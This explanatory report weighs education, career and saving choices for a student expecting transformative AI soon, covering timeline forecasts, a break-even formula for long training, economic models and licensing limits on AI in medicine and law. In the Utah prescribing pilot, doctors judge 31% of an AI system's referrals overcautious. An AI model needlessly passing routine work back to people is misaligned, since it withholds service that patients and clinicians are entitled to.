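# Education, Career and Saving Decisions When Transformative AI May Be Near

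## The decisions, the forecasts and the possible worlds

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In this report, it does so mainly by replacing most human labour. Some researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect it within ten years. People who share that expectation still have to decide about schooling, work and money, and most advice on those subjects assumes that a young person will earn wages for the next forty years.

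A 22-year-old in the United States has a place at medical school, a little money in the bank and a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive before 2032. She must decide whether to train as a doctor or give up the place and work now, how much to save, and what to invest in. These choices constrain one another. Medical school takes four years and residency at least three more, so if she starts in 2027 she will practise independently in 2034 at the earliest, probably in debt and with few savings. By her own forecast, AGI will probably have existed for at least two years by then.

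AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though sources set the threshold in different places. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and it is "short" if most of the probability lies within ten years. Human capital is the skills, knowledge and credentials that raise what a person can earn by working. Financial capital is savings and investments that yield income without work. Medical school turns money and years into human capital, which loses its value if AI replaces most labour. Financial capital might gain or lose value in that case.

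### Forecasts in late 2026

The most prominent forecast of a short timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors think this will likely happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of that before 2028 at 35–65%.

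Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They infer that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, then gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

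Twelve days later Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that excels at everything, because that step may need data from fields outside AI research. For a prospective doctor this objection matters most, because medicine is one of those fields. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speedup. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he converts into a gain of about 1.3 times. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI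 are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than the influential forecasts imply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these views in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

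Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold a different kind of slower view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society can change only as fast as people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They also ask how regulators and researchers could make those trials faster. Kapoor and Narayanan had already likened AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Neither essay depends on AGI arriving late, so someone who expects it early could still agree with most of what they argue.

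Surveys give later dates than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a strict definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The student is far more confident that AGI will come soon. Her view is closer to that of users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median date in mid-2026 for the first general AI system,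 under the site's own criteria, was November 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, which is some reason to move the experts' dates earlier.

Someone who cannot judge this dispute can follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for a distribution that spans decades. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and a person with a narrow forecast gives almost no weight to the chance that some of them see the question more clearly. The forecasters' own distributions are also wide. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential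 terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A planner who assumed the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their dates earlier, so the numbers are out of date. The argument from disagreement still mostly holds, because informed people still disagreed after METR's report. It is also a reason not to be complacent, because Ord's interval leaves a 10% chance of arrival within three years. For the student, "probably before 2032" might mean 55% or 90%, and at 55% she has nearly an even chance of living through a decade or more in which doctors earn what they earn now.

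### Why a job may stop paying earlier or later than AGI

These dates are not forecasts of when a doctor's income will fall, and the definitions alone allow for a gap between the two. Under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition, a system can count as AGI even if it costs an employer five times as much as the employee and cannot examine a patient or hold a scalpel.

*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, an essay for general readers from early 2026, divides the path from a new AI ability to a changed economy into three steps. The ability takes months to develop, its cost then falls over quarters or years, and firms take years to reorganize their work around it. The second step looks short, given the essay's cited estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell at least several hundredfold in under three years. Even a 200-fold fall over three years would eliminate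 a fivefold cost disadvantage in less than a year.

The length of the last step is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, that asked 69 leading economists, among others, about the effects of AI on the United States. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, some 10 million jobs, to AI. To explain their growth forecasts, some noted that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread,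 and others that power plants and data centres take years to build.

These numbers are strikingly mild for a world with robots of that kind, and the economists gave them before the evidence of autumn 2026. AI agents might help a factory owner redesign the factory, which electric motors could not do. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* estimates that automating remote work alone could multiply output between 2 and 100 times within one or two decades. However, some of the delay comes from decisions that people are entitled to take slowly, such as whether to license a machine to prescribe medicine or who is liable when it errs, and more capable AI would not obviously speed these up. The economists may well have put too much weight on past technologies, but a lag of some years seems more likely than none.

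The lag between AGI's arrival and any collapse in doctors' pay matters to the student as much as the arrival date does. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031. If pay collapses two years later, she never earns a fully qualified doctor's salary, whereas if it collapses fifteen years later, she earns that salary for twelve years.

Pay can also fall before AGI. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites a 2025 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a significant relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the roles most exposed to AI, while total US employment held steady. AI can lower pay without replacing workers. Tax software left accountants in business, but with a smaller and less profitable role. A student who turns down medical school for a junior office job because they expect AGI soon may be entering the part of the labour market that AI affects first.

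### Four worlds

The value of schooling and savings depends on when transformative AI arrives and what kind of world follows. Four possibilities cover most of what the literature discusses. "Transfers" are government payments to people, funded by taxes or other public income.

| World | What schooling is worth | What savings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change: AI spreads over decades and most adults still work for pay | It pays back over a career, though some professions lose ground | About what they are worth now, for emergencies and retirement |
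| Abundance widely shared: AI does most work and everyone lives well | Little in pay; whatever the learning is worth for its own sake | They buy extras and scarce goods, but nobody needs them for security |
| Wages collapse without adequate transfers: AI does most work and its owners keep most of the income | Little or nothing in pay, and student debt may remain | More than in any other world, if the law still protects property |
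| Catastrophe: AI kills most people, or humanity permanently loses control | Nothing beyond what it gave before the event | Nothing beyond what people spent before the event |

"Slow change" refers to the labour market, and it could happen even with very capable machines. The economists' rapid scenario fits in or near this category because, in it, most of the people who work today would still be working in 2050.

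The second and third worlds differ far more in their politics than in their technology. 80,000 Hours reasons that if world output grew a hundredfold, welfare spending would probably grow about a hundredfold too. This assumes governments keep collecting and spending the same share of income, which is in doubt once most income goes to the owners of AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of national wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a level last seen in 1939. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 71.8% of them supported help with retraining, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income. Retraining is useful when change is slow, but it helps little if there are few jobs to retrain for.

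One world can also lead into another. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* argues that people may lose their jobs years before cheap AI services make life better. It cites the English industrial revolution as a precedent, since output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. Someone who expects shared abundance eventually could therefore still need savings to live on until it arrives.

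There are no agreed probabilities for the four possible worlds. Mowshowitz considers it realistic, although unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. A better-known forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is about a much smaller event that would leave almost everyone's career and savings intact. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

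### Securing one's own life and influencing how AI turns out

Much of the published advice on careers and short timelines is written for people who want to affect how AI turns out. The student may share that aim, but she also has to earn a living, and the two aims can call for different choices under the same forecast.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, writes for readers with the altruistic aim. It thinks AGI might arrive in three to five years and expects unusually influential opportunities to continue for one to ten years afterwards, so the period to plan for is the next 4 to 15 years. On that timeline, spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. It suggests that people under 24 mostly build skills and connections, that people over 30 mostly use the ones they have, and that everyone keep a backup plan in case AGI comes late or not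 at all. It tells most beginners to expect one to three years of preparation. Medical training, which takes seven years or more, fits poorly into a period of 4 to 15 years, even if it raises the student's income.

People who want personal security and people who want to help others differ most in how they weigh catastrophe. Someone who considers only her own security can almost ignore it when comparing medical school with a job, because neither a degree nor savings would help her in a catastrophe. The possibility only gives her a reason to enjoy the years before it. For an altruist, catastrophe is the outcome most worth preventing, and a small change in its probability can outweigh everything else in the comparison. The two aims also affect when to spend money. A donor who hopes to reduce the risk wants the money spent before transformative AI arrives, while a saver who fears for her wages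 wants it available afterwards.

Ord also writes for people who work on the AI transition. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This calculation does not apply to a salary, because it treats the book's benefit as arriving all at once. A doctor's pay comes year by year over three decades or more, after a long wait, and each year's pay is less likely to arrive than the previous year's.

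## How an uncertain end date changes the value of long training

Economists value future pay, such as a doctor's, by calculating its present value. They reduce each payment to account for the interest the money could have earned in the meantime, then add up the results. They can include the chance that AI ends this pay in the same calculation.

### The break-even formula

Suppose training costs C a year for T years, including fees and the pay the student could have earned in a job. The qualification then brings an earnings premium P, the extra yearly income over the best alternative, for the N years until retirement. Money earns interest at a rate r. The hazard rate h is the chance in any given year that the premium ends for good, if it has not ended already.

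With continuous compounding, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. If the hazard is constant, the probability that the premium still exists after t years is e^(−ht). On average, then, a dollar of premium due in t years is worth

e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r+h)t)

so the hazard simply adds to the interest rate. A student who faces 3% interest and a 10% hazard should value the premium as if interest were 13% and nothing threatened it.

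The expected costs shrink in the same way, provided she stops training as soon as the premium ends. Adding up each stream over time gives:

- Present value of the costs: C × (1 − e^(−(r+h)T)) / (r+h)
- Present value of the premium: P × e^(−(r+h)T) × (1 − e^(−(r+h)N)) / (r+h)

Training breaks even when these are equal, which happens when

P/C = (e^((r+h)T) − 1) / (1 − e^(−(r+h)N))

The right-hand side is the smallest premium that justifies the training, as a multiple of the cost of one year of training. The table assumes r = 3% and 40 years of training and work combined, so N is 33 after seven years of training and 38 after two. The premium has an even chance of having ended by the median date, which equals 0.693/h.

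| Hazard per year | Median date | Required P/C, seven years of training | Required P/C, two years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 4.0 | 0.58 |

If a year of training costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay, a seven-year qualification must raise annual income by about $22,000 to break even when there is no hazard, $90,000 at a hazard of 10% and $240,000 at 20%. The corresponding figures for a two-year qualification are $5,500, $18,000 and $35,000.

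The long course loses more value because the premium is more likely to end before the student can collect any of it. At a 10% annual hazard, the premium has a 50% chance of surviving seven years of training and an 82% chance of surviving two. Students who qualify before it ends can expect to collect it for just under ten years after either course, because a constant hazard does not depend on how much time has passed.

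The formula also gives the median date at which training breaks even. If the premium equals the yearly cost of training, seven years of study break even when the median date is about ten and a half years away, and two years of study when it is a little over two years away.

These median dates are for the end of the premium, not for AGI. Suppose the student with a place at medical school starts in 2027, puts the median date for AGI at 2031 and expects doctors' pay to hold up for five years after that. Her median date for the end of the premium is then 2036, nine years after she starts. That implies a constant hazard of about 7.7% a year and a required P/C of 1.15.

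### The years left to use a skill

The reasoning behind the formula is much older than the worry about AGI. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, explained why people do most of their investing in skills when they are young: they have longer to collect the returns. In his model a person divides each year between earning and learning, up to a retirement date that is known in advance. An extra unit of skill that earns $1 a year, with Y years left to work, is worth

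(1 − e^(−(r+d)Y)) / (r+d)

where d is the rate at which skills deteriorate. This value falls to zero at retirement. Ben-Porath remarks that deterioration has exactly the same effect as interest, and a hazard can take its place in the formula, because losing 10% of a skill's value every year and running a 10% risk of losing all of it come to the same thing on average.

A 22-year-old with 40 working years ahead and a 10% annual hazard should value a new skill about as highly as someone who faces no hazard and is nine years from retirement. At a 20% hazard, the comparison is with someone less than five years from retirement, an age when few people start medical school.

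Ben-Porath also assumes that people can borrow as much as they like at the rate r, but students often pay more than 3%. At 7% interest, seven years of training require a P/C of 0.70 even without accounting for AI.

There is good evidence that people respond to a shorter horizon. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who started with the same risk of Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal disorder of the nervous system, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation. The carriers completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so a life expectancy 10% shorter went with college attendance about 10% lower. The effect is large and in the direction the theory predicts, though the parallel with AI is imperfect, because the disease ends a person's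 life and not just the return on a degree, and early symptoms might make study harder.

Many economists had attributed the long rise in schooling to longer lives. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, showed that this explanation requires people to work more over their lifetimes as they live longer, and that American men born between 1840 and 1970 did not. This challenges a historical use of the theory, but the theory still applies to an individual's decision about training. If anything, the objection makes clearer that the value of training depends on how long a person will work, which AI could cut short even for someone who lives to 95.

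### What a constant hazard leaves out

Under a constant hazard, the premium is equally likely to end in any year, provided it has lasted until then. This is implausible for medicine, because no system available today could do a doctor's whole job and regulators would need time to approve one that could. The hazard is probably low at first and higher later. It may eventually fall again, because if AI has not replaced doctors by 2040, whatever prevented it might last. In a reply to a reader about its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project noted that growth in computing power and human research labour slows further into the future, which spreads the late end of the forecast over more years.

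The table below compares three patterns that all have a median date of about seven years.

| Hazard over time | Chance the premium lasts 20 years | Required P/C, seven years of training | Required P/C, two years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for ten years, then 3% | 27% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 10% throughout | 14% | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| None for 3.5 years, then 20% | 4% | 3.1 | 0.37 |

The required premium for seven years of training more than triples from the top row to the bottom, although the median barely changes. Long training pays off mainly if AI comes late, so its value depends on how likely that is. Two students who both expect AI in "about seven years" could reasonably make opposite choices about medical school if they disagree about the chance of a late arrival. That disagreement would matter much less for a two-year course.

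AI may also cut the pay of the job the student would otherwise take. This lowers the opportunity cost of training and raises the premium, which is the difference between her pay in the profession and her pay in that job. Suppose a year of training costs $20,000 in fees and $40,000 in lost pay (C = $60,000), and the qualification brings a premium (P) of $40,000 a year. P/C is then 0.67, too low to justify seven years of training at a 10% hazard. If AI cuts pay in the alternative job by $20,000 a year and leaves pay in the profession unchanged, C falls to $40,000, P rises to $60,000, and P/C rises to 1.5, which is about enough. Training is now the student's better option, although she is no richer than before.

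Branco, Carrillo and Iglesias (2025) found that Americans who grew up in areas where industrial robots had become common were more likely to complete a bachelor's degree, apparently because the robots raised the reward for skill and lowered the pay students gave up by studying. But robots mostly replaced manual work, which a degree helped people avoid, whereas generative AI is better at the office tasks that graduates do.

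Early evidence on pay suggests that the pattern may differ this time. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) estimates that, around the arrival of generative AI, the pay gain from an extra year of schooling fell, while the gain from an extra year of experience rose early in careers and fell late in them. One possible explanation in the paper is that AI supplies knowledge that people can write down, which schools teach, and makes judgement learned through practice more valuable. If so, a student in long training gives up a few years of starting salary and also the increase in later pay that those years of work would have brought.

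That argument assumes she can find a job that teaches her something. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where workers acquire skill through the tasks they perform and some later become managers. Automation changes which tasks are left for them to learn from. If an AI system does the tasks she would have learned from, a junior job is a poor substitute for training, even if the pay is the same. A student would therefore do well to compare medical school with the specific job she has been offered.

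The premium may also rise before it ends. While AI can do only part of a job, the people who do the rest become a bottleneck and can earn more. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* describes GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI. Under the model's default assumptions, average wages rise about tenfold, then crash in the late 2030s when machines take over the last human tasks. If humans keep 1% of tasks forever, wages in the model rise indefinitely.

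A boom of that kind benefits anyone who qualifies before it ends. Suppose a student starts in 2027 and all premiums end in 2037. With steady pay, seven years of training requires a P/C of 2.7. If pay, fees and premiums all grow by 20% a year until the crash, the required P/C falls to about 1.0. For two years of training, it falls from 0.29 to 0.10. The boom therefore restores much of the value of long training, but short training still requires only a tenth of the premium that long training does.

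There are faint signs of such a boom among graduates. The Washington think tank EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* describes a study that combined LinkedIn profiles with the syllabuses of 3 million courses. After the launch of ChatGPT, students whose degrees were highly exposed to AI earned higher salaries and found jobs more quickly. Students who avoid exposed subjects would expect the opposite, though the result is little evidence of what those graduates will earn in 2035.

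Finally, a student can stop partway. The break-even formula already includes some of the value of this option, since it assumes that she leaves on the day the premium ends. If she had to bear all seven years of costs even if the premium ended early, the required P/C would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 at a 10% hazard and from 4.0 to 7.3 at 20%. For a two-year course, it would rise only from 0.30 to 0.33 at 10% and from 0.58 to 0.71 at 20%. The freedom to leave is therefore worth most on long courses, and large debts taken on early reduce it. She might do better still by leaving when the outlook worsens, before the premium ends.

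By the same logic, finishing is easier to justify for people who are nearly done. Money and years already spent do not count, so a student with one year left of a seven-year course needs a P/C of only 0.14 at a 10% hazard, or 0.26 at 20%, for finishing to be worthwhile.

### How other students' choices affect pay

The formula treats the premium as fixed, but if thousands of students avoid the same profession, it will be short of workers and its pay will rise. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, includes this effect in an overlapping-generations model, where each generation trains when young and works when old. People choose among 13 fields and trades or no training. In the model, AI raises or lowers the demand for each kind of worker by an unknown amount, and some of these amounts are much harder to predict than others.

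People in the model dislike risk, so they value a training path at its expected wage (in logarithms) minus a penalty proportional to the variance of AI's effect. When one path becomes more uncertain, some people leave it, and the resulting scarcity of workers raises the expected wage of those who stay. Rising demand for a path attracts newcomers, whose competition reduces the wage gain.

With Palazzo's parameters, the equations imply that an extra penalty of 10 percentage points on one small profession cuts employment there by about 6% and raises its expected wage by about 2%, which offsets only about a fifth of the added risk. The people who remain are mostly those who like the work or find the training easy. If expected demand for a small profession rises by 10%, its expected wage rises by about 8%.

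Palazzo measures AI's expected effect by how much the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections changed between the 2021 and 2024 editions. Palazzo measures uncertainty as the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform in theory and the share it performs now, then scales it so that the average penalty across all paths is 10%. Employment and wages come from US data for 2022.

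Architecture is the most uncertain path, and its employment falls by 4% even though expected demand for architects rises. The fall of up to 7% in the paper's abstract comes from a variant with an average penalty of 15%. Across all paths, expected wages range from 6% below to 6% above their 2022 level. Medicine is among the professions that would gain workers if uncertainty did not matter.

These wage changes are small partly because of the model's inputs and assumptions. The official projections it uses do not account for transformative AI, and they changed after 2021 for reasons other than AI, including the recovery from the pandemic. The measure of uncertainty is also questionable, since it would count a job as perfectly safe if AI already did everything in it that AI theoretically could. The model also assumes that everyone works, so AI can move people between professions but cannot make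 them unemployed.

For a student who expects transformative AI soon, the model's most serious limitation is that it has only two periods and no date for AI's arrival. Training takes one period on every path, so an apprentice cook and a future surgeon wait equally long to be paid. The model can help her choose between fields if change is slow, but she can't use it to judge whether seven years of training is too long. If AI takes over the profession altogether, a shortage of trained workers will not raise her pay.

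It is also unclear how strongly students react to this kind of uncertainty. Two relevant experiments have not reported results. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026), a registered experiment, gives people information about AI and tests whether their preferred fields change. *Adapting to AI*, a planned field experiment, will follow undergraduates' choice of major through university records.

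### Which skills keep their premium

Other recent models examine which kinds of training will hold their value. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the premium for mental skills that people can reduce to explicit rules falls if AI's tasks can replace human tasks. If AI's tasks instead need human tasks as a complement, human skill becomes the bottleneck and education pays more. The paper treats which case holds as an open empirical question and suggests that the college premium could fall for computer science while it rises for nursing or management. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that humans will keep a lasting role in tasks that draw on first-hand experience, which AI's training data does not contain. In Wong's model, cheaper AI raises the pay for some of these skills.

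*AI and Human Capital Accumulation* (Lu and Ma, 2026) models an economy in which AI narrows the premium for mid-level skills and raises the return to top expertise. Anticipating this, some people move down to less skilled work while others train for top jobs. In an extension of the model, AI also raises the level of skill that top jobs require.

Anyone with a short timeline faces a dilemma, because top expertise takes the longest to acquire. The skills with the best prospects could be the ones a student has the least chance of using. If a higher entry bar raises a profession's training from seven years to nine, the required P/C at a 10% hazard rises from 1.5 to 2.3.

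Schools may make matters worse by misjudging which skills to teach. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school planner who notices that AI makes some skills easier to teach but ignores that AI will later lower the pay for them. The planner devotes too much time to those skills, and the error grows as AI spreads. In one version, students end up with intermediate programming ability, the level most exposed to automation, when they would have been better off with either basic or advanced training. The model assumes that AI tends to replace the same skills it helps teach, and the evidence for this is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help teach various skills, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.38 across 90 skills) with a language model's ranking of how replaceable each skill is. Still, a course that AI has made quick and pleasant may be teaching a skill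 that employers will soon stop paying for.

### The advice against long training

80,000 Hours advises readers to be cautious about starting long training, such as a PhD or medicine, because AI automation is already moving faster than earlier waves of technology, could speed up, and has effects that are hard to predict. It doesn't have the same worry about one or two years of training. The break-even numbers support this distinction, since a two-year course at a 10% hazard needs a smaller premium than a seven-year course with no hazard.

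Each exception to the advice changes a term in the formula. True expertise may become more valuable, which would raise P. A student who can do useful work during the course, or who has no good alternative, has a lower C. Someone who expects slow progress in AI has a lower h. If several of these exceptions apply, a person could sensibly begin a long course. Someone who wants to study medicine but expects AGI by 2032 would have to rely on the three exceptions that don't assume slow progress.

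The organisation thinks most students should still finish college because a degree makes them much more employable, though it considers the case for dropping out stronger than it used to be. It usually warns against leaving without an offer of paid work. Impatient students can try to get such an offer sooner, for instance through summer projects, or finish their degree faster.

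## Whether to train for medicine, law or another licensed profession

Governments allow only licence holders to do certain kinds of work, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court. This gives doctors and lawyers some protection from AI, and the case for medical or law school depends heavily on how long that protection lasts.

### The case against starting

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and left to start Integral AI, said in 2025 that taking an advanced degree in medicine or law means throwing away several years of one's life. He also complained that medical schools teach outdated material and rely on memorization (Al-Sibai, *Founder of Google's Generative AI Team Says Don't Even Bother*).

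In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted on a podcast covered by Fortune that by 2030 there will probably be more Tesla robots that are "great surgeons" than there are surgeons on Earth. Someone who enters medical school in 2027 and trains in general surgery will finish in 2036.

Aditya Jain, a Harvard medical student, explains in Doximity's *Why I Didn't Apply to Residency … and What I’m Doing Instead* why he is founding a health company rather than entering residency, the paid hospital training that follows medical school. He describes seeing a patient through an AI platform that had already read the records, conducted the interview and drafted the note, which left him to press "approve". He doesn't expect doctors to disappear in his lifetime, but thinks the job may shrink to being a "customer service representative with liability". He adds that much of residency is routine service that teaches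 little, and that doctors who finish it at 35, in debt and perhaps with a family, are less free to try something risky.

For these arguments to show that a degree won't pay off, four things must be true. AI must be able to do the work, the law must permit it to, hospitals and clients must use it in place of people, and cheaper services must not attract so much new demand that professionals stay busy anyway. Tarifi and Musk focus almost entirely on whether AI can do the work. Jain accepts that the law will keep doctors in place but argues that their skills will be worth less.

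### Whether AI can do the work

Jain's main evidence is a radiology benchmark on which board-certified specialists score 83% and residents 45%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 30%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%. Jain calls this a gain of 27 points in a year, although the two scores he gives differ by 21. At either pace, a general-purpose model would match the specialists during 2027. Progress could slow near the top of the scale, and radiologists do more than read scans. But a student who starts medical school in 2027 won't be a radiologist until about 2036, so the forecast could be wrong by several years and still support Jain's point.

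AI has also been tested with real patients. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%, so the doctor and the AI agreed on a renewal in about two-thirds of all requests. The doctors thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

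Prescription renewals are among the easiest decisions a doctor makes, and an AI's agreement with a doctor does not prove that the patient is better off. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, which claimed that AI alone is likely to give better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors working with or without AI. It predicted that AI would be ready for such tasks in "maybe many" workflows by 2030. Two of its writers may have a financial interest in the forecast, since Neal Khosla runs a health company and Vinod Khosla founded an investment firm. If they are right, though,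 requiring a doctor to check the AI's work would make patients worse off, and politicians would find the requirement hard to defend for long.

Musk's claim about surgery has much weaker support. For it to come true, his company would have to build enormous numbers of robots with a surgeon's dexterity, and it has missed ambitious production targets for this robot. A student could reasonably expect AI to outperform doctors at diagnosis by 2030 and still expect human surgeons to be operating years later.

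### What a licence reserves to people

Patients cannot write their own prescriptions, however good their AI is. State law normally reserves prescribing to doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners. A state can suspend its own rules, as Utah has, but it can't waive federal ones. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that Utah's new pilots remain subject to the federal prescription requirement, controlled substance rules and the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical devices. Musk's robots, if they existed, would probably need that agency's approval too.

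Someone must also answer for mistakes. Utah's agreements do not shield the companies or their clinicians from lawsuits, and they leave the professional standard of care unchanged. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget cites, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if an AI error injures a patient. Until that is settled, a hospital has good reason to want a doctor to take responsibility for the decision. Jain's "representative with liability" can charge for carrying legal risk, at least while few people do so, even if the role may sound like a demotion.

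Insurers' payment rules also favor doctors over software. Medicare's fee schedule pays for a clinician's work, practice expenses and liability at each encounter, which fits poorly with software that costs almost nothing to run each additional time. But in July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, starting in 2027 with 21 billing codes, including some for reading electrocardiograms and retinal images. This would give AI companies income that is less tied to a doctor's procedure.

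Law has similar protections. California Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI. The responsible lawyer must also personally verify every citation in a court filing, even if a colleague has already checked it. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* points out that the statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". Firms built around AI can still operate, but a lawyer who approves the output without reviewing it may break the law. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) describes a New York bill that would require a person to verify appeal briefs written with AI.

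But a lawyer's licence has a gap that a doctor's does not, because people may represent themselves in court. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found text flagged as AI-written in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The case in the title, pending in a federal court in Illinois, involves a woman whose lawyer told her she could not reopen a disability settlement. Her former employer's insurer argues that OpenAI practised law without a licence by helping her with legal work anyway. If the court agrees, lawyers will gain some protection from chatbots. Otherwise, they will keep their monopoly on representing others, but some of their clients will do without them.

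### How the protection can fail

The most direct threat to a licence is a change in the law on who or what may do the work. On 5 October 2026, Utah went beyond prescription renewals and let Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot covers eight creams and gels and may be extended by two years. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it.

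Doctors review the app's work less closely as the pilot proceeds. They check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. From then on, they check at least 10% each month. The app moves to a lighter stage of review only if its decisions match the reviewing doctors' at least 95% of the time and it never misses a case that it should have passed to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the 95% standard, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

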